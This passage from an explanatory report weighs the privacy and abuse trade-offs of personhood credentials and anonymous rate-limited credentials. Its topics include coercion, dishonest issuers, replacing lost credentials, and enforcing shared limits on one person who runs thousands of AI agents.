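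Coercion is harder to prevent. A government could deny credentials to its critics, and an employer or a trafficker could force people to hand theirs over. The Institute for National Strategic Studies also warns that whoever controls the Orbs could track people across borders. Adler and colleagues' design addresses tracking, since the issuer can't see where anyone uses a credential. It does much less to prevent coercion, because a person acting under threat can pass any repeat check, and a choice of issuers doesn't help in a country that blocks all but one.

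Issuers would also have considerable power over services, since a dishonest one could create a million genuine-looking credentials for people who don't exist. Adler and colleagues recommend independent audits. Mozilla proposes that browsers send encrypted reports that reveal only totals. A site could then learn that most of its abuse came through one source, but not which users that source had vouched for.

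Cloudflare raises a more general worry that websites could use a system built to prove one thing to require proof of others. A site that now asks for proof of a solved CAPTCHA might later ask for proof of a recent phone, which would exclude people with old ones. Cloudflare responds that websites already turn people away by collecting details about their devices or making them log in. This is a good argument for replacing those methods with credentials, but a site could add credentials and keep collecting the details.

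Replacing lost credentials creates a conflict between privacy and the per-person limit. If someone loses the phone that holds their credential, the issuer has to replace the credential. If the old one still works, people can get a second identity by claiming to have lost a phone. To cancel the old one, the issuer needs some record of which credential belongs to whom, and the system is supposed to keep as little of that as possible. Short expiry dates help because the old credential soon stops working on its own. If credentials last a month, the issuer can replace lost ones immediately and let a few people hold two for several weeks, or make everyone who loses one wait until it expires.

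### What a service can no longer add up

These systems hide the very links that aggregation relies on:

| What the user presents | What one service can add up | What several services can add up together |
|---|---|---|
| Name and checked ID | everything the person does there | everything, if they share records |
| Personhood credential | everything under one pseudonym | nothing, from the credential alone |
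| ARC credential | nothing, though it can refuse use above the limit | nothing, from the credential alone |

In practice, a service may still be able to link requests through IP addresses, cookies or timing. This weakens the privacy of honest users but also gives the service some chance of spotting a controller with many credentials.

A cap on anonymous users has to be set correctly in advance, because nobody can investigate their activity later. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft built on ARC, acknowledges that its method can't support lists of banned users or audits of what a bot has done. With ARC credentials alone, Anthropic would have seen the similar requests in the alleged distillation campaigns but not which of them came from the same account.

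ARC therefore suits limits where nobody can do much harm within one allowance, such as the number of web pages a visitor may load. It works poorly for futures positions or campaign contributions, where regulators need to find out afterwards who was acting together. A personhood credential is more flexible, because a service can still review everything done under one pseudonym and ban that pseudonym.

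### One person with 5,000 agents

A personhood credential shows that a real person is behind an agent, but not how many other agents that person has. According to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* (2026), World's AgentKit lets agents carry proof that a verified human backs them. Suppose one person runs 5,000 agents and a service allows 1,000 requests a day. If the service only checks that each agent has a human behind it and applies the limit per agent, the agents can make 5 million requests a day in total. If it applies the limit to the person's pseudonym, the agents have to share 1,000. The shared limit works like the pooled budgets that owners can set for their own agents, except that the service enforces it without knowing who the owner is.

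Agents that share a rate-limited credential need to coordinate. If two agents use the same number from an ARC counter, they produce the same tag, so the site refuses the second request and can link the two. The owner therefore needs one program to hand out the numbers. With credit tokens, the agents would have to take turns, which would be slow for a large group.

Adler and colleagues think a credential could signal that someone credible is supervising an agent, because the owner risks suspension if the agent misbehaves. The owner then has a reason to care about the results, but still doesn't have time to watch 5,000 agents. People harmed by an agent also can't learn from the credential whom to sue, so it provides less than the "thin" identity that Arbel and colleagues want.

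Per-person credentials don't fit companies well. A firm with 300 employees could run its agents on their 300 genuine personal credentials and get 300 allowances. Mozilla would let a company that operates agents vouch for them itself, leaving each site to decide whether to trust it. A site can then limit each customer only if the company vouches for customers rather than for individual agent instances.
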